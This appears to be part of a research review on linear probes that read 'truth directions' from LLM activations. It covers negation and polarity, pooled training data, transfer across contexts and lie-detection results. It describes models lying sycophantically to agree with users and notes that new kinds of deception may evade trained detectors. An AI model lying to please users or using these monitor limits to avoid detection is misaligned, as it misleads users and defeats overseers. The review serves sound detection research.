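In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. They measured how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones by AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a fully inverted ranking.

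From layer 4 on, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became good only in the middle layers. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have revealed the problem in the early layers.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. If we treat these shares of variance as squared lengths, this matches the formula, because the probe's ranking is inverted where t_P is longer and correct where t_G is longer.

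The same figures give a rough estimate of how balanced the training data must be. If the share of affirmative statements exceeds the share of negated ones by m, the pooled difference in means is t_G + m·t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this difference ranks both kinds of statement correctly as long as |m| is less than |t_G|²/|t_P|². At layer 7 that ratio is about 0.26, so affirmative statements can make up 37% to 63% of the data. At layer 12, any mixture that contains both kinds works. Logistic regression should tolerate more imbalance, because activations in mixed data vary a lot along t_P within both the true and the false statements, which lowers the weight on t_P.

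Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. They interpret this to mean that the model first computes something like close association and later a more abstract feature that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence.

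Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in several models, including versions of LLaMA and Gemma, and called it universal. Poulis and colleagues dispute this. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong, so the pattern may be a passing stage in the model's processing. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that one direction carries the truth of facts the model knows. Adding further dimensions did not separate true from false statements any better, which suggests that two dimensions are not always needed.

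This disagreement doesn't affect the case for pooling, because if t_P is weak, pooling has less to cancel and a balanced training set does no harm.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark tested pooling directly. They trained probes on statements about cities, with and without their negations, and on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with and without the matching "smaller than" statements. In both cases, adding the opposite statements raised the probes' average accuracy on other datasets.

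Their explanation, which amounts to the cancellation argument, is that training on both datasets reduces the influence of any non-truth feature that correlates positively with truth in one and negatively in the other.

One such feature, which is easy to measure, is the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement's text. Its correlation with truth is 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89. The average correlation is 0.11 for the city pair and 0.03 for the Spanish pair, so text probability predicts truth strongly within each half of the data but very weakly across the whole.

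The number statements are an even cleaner case. They use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, which form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, exactly the size of each dataset. Every "larger than" statement therefore has a "smaller than" counterpart with the same numbers and the opposite label, so any cue based only on which number comes first must cancel when the two datasets are pooled.

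*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how far wording alone could explain the published results. It compared Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes with classifiers trained, without any language model, on short sequences of letters and words from the statements. The table gives their accuracies, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
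|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |

In the second row, the wording classifier gets every statement wrong because everything it learned about the numbers reverses. The probe on the 13B model does almost as badly, which suggests that it learned a similar cue. In the last two rows, wording is useless but the probes are nearly perfect, so they must have found something in the activations that the text alone does not provide.

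The rows with single and pooled training sets use different tests, so the table does not measure the gain from pooling. Marks and Tegmark's averages do, but for cities, most of the gain came from one test set, the negated Spanish statements. We would expect this if pooling cancels the polarity direction and does little else. The gain from adding "smaller than" statements is harder to explain as familiarity with particular words, since the other test sets look nothing like comparisons of numbers.

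Pooling also didn't always produce a good probe. For the 70B model, the difference-in-means probe trained on cities and their negations did poorly overall, though it scored 99% on negated Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the poor overall performance.

They also tested whether the model uses the probes' directions, by shifting the activations of Spanish statements along each direction and measuring how much the model changed its answer about whether the statement was true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. For the 13B model and difference-in-means probes, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect of shifting false statements toward true from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to another probe's training data made that probe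 more accurate but lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Differences between language models

How much a probe needs negated training examples depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, for six topics including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

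| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, gave similar results on the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the language model, not the probing method, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

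The trend is plausible, but an AUROC of 0.5 is a low threshold, and the team tested each model at only one layer. For the Llama-3.1-8B models, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Near that layer, small differences between topics could push the score above or below 0.5, and a test a few layers later might have given a better result. Larger models aren't always more consistent, since the probe trained on cities did worse on negated cities with LLaMA-2-70B than with LLaMA-2-13B.

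### What balanced negation leaves in place

Adding negated statements cancels only the features that reverse when "not" appears. Suppose a feature tracks truth only for statements about places. It has the same sign for the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", so a probe trained on cities and negated cities will keep it, even though it may be useless for Spanish words or arithmetic. Adding negations also doesn't cancel features tied to the length of a text or to the question in the prompt.

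Some probes still transfer well. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together, and the probes also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" for some topics. They also report good transfer to question answering. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained on simple statements, was 93.8% accurate in 52 more realistic scenarios where the model itself produced the lies.

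Other tasks need a different direction. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the difficulty of counting may not be the only reason the first probe did worse.

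The prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Balancing affirmative and negated statements in the training set can't remove this difference, because both kinds share the same prompt.

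Surrounding text has similar effects. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output often changes with context that should not affect whether a statement is true. According to Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, the truth directions with and without context are roughly perpendicular in early layers and converge in middle layers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transfer well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier.

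The obvious response is to pool many more kinds of data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets. These probes transferred much better than probes trained on a single dataset, and the variety of the data mattered more than its amount. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on separate tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions. The two findings are compatible, because a pooled probe can combine several such directions.

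Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make this argument with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or ethics, mostly worked on the other four. They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- In sycophantic lying, the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
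- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.

The second kind reverses the relation between literal truth and the label by design. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance. But probes trained on ordinary truths scored near chance on the second kind, where a probe that used only literal truth would score close to 0. They probably respond to a mixture of literal truth and other features.

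A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including both kinds of lying. Literal truth alone can't explain this, because it gives the wrong answer in the inverted domain. The probe must be using something else, perhaps a combination that works in every training domain even though its parts don't, like X2 + X3 in the earlier example. Ying and colleagues suggest that such general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones.

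Their steering experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fits that suggestion. Shifting the model along most domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while shifting it along the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. If the general direction is a sum of this kind, its success on the training domains is weak evidence that it can detect a kind of lie that none of them contains. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.
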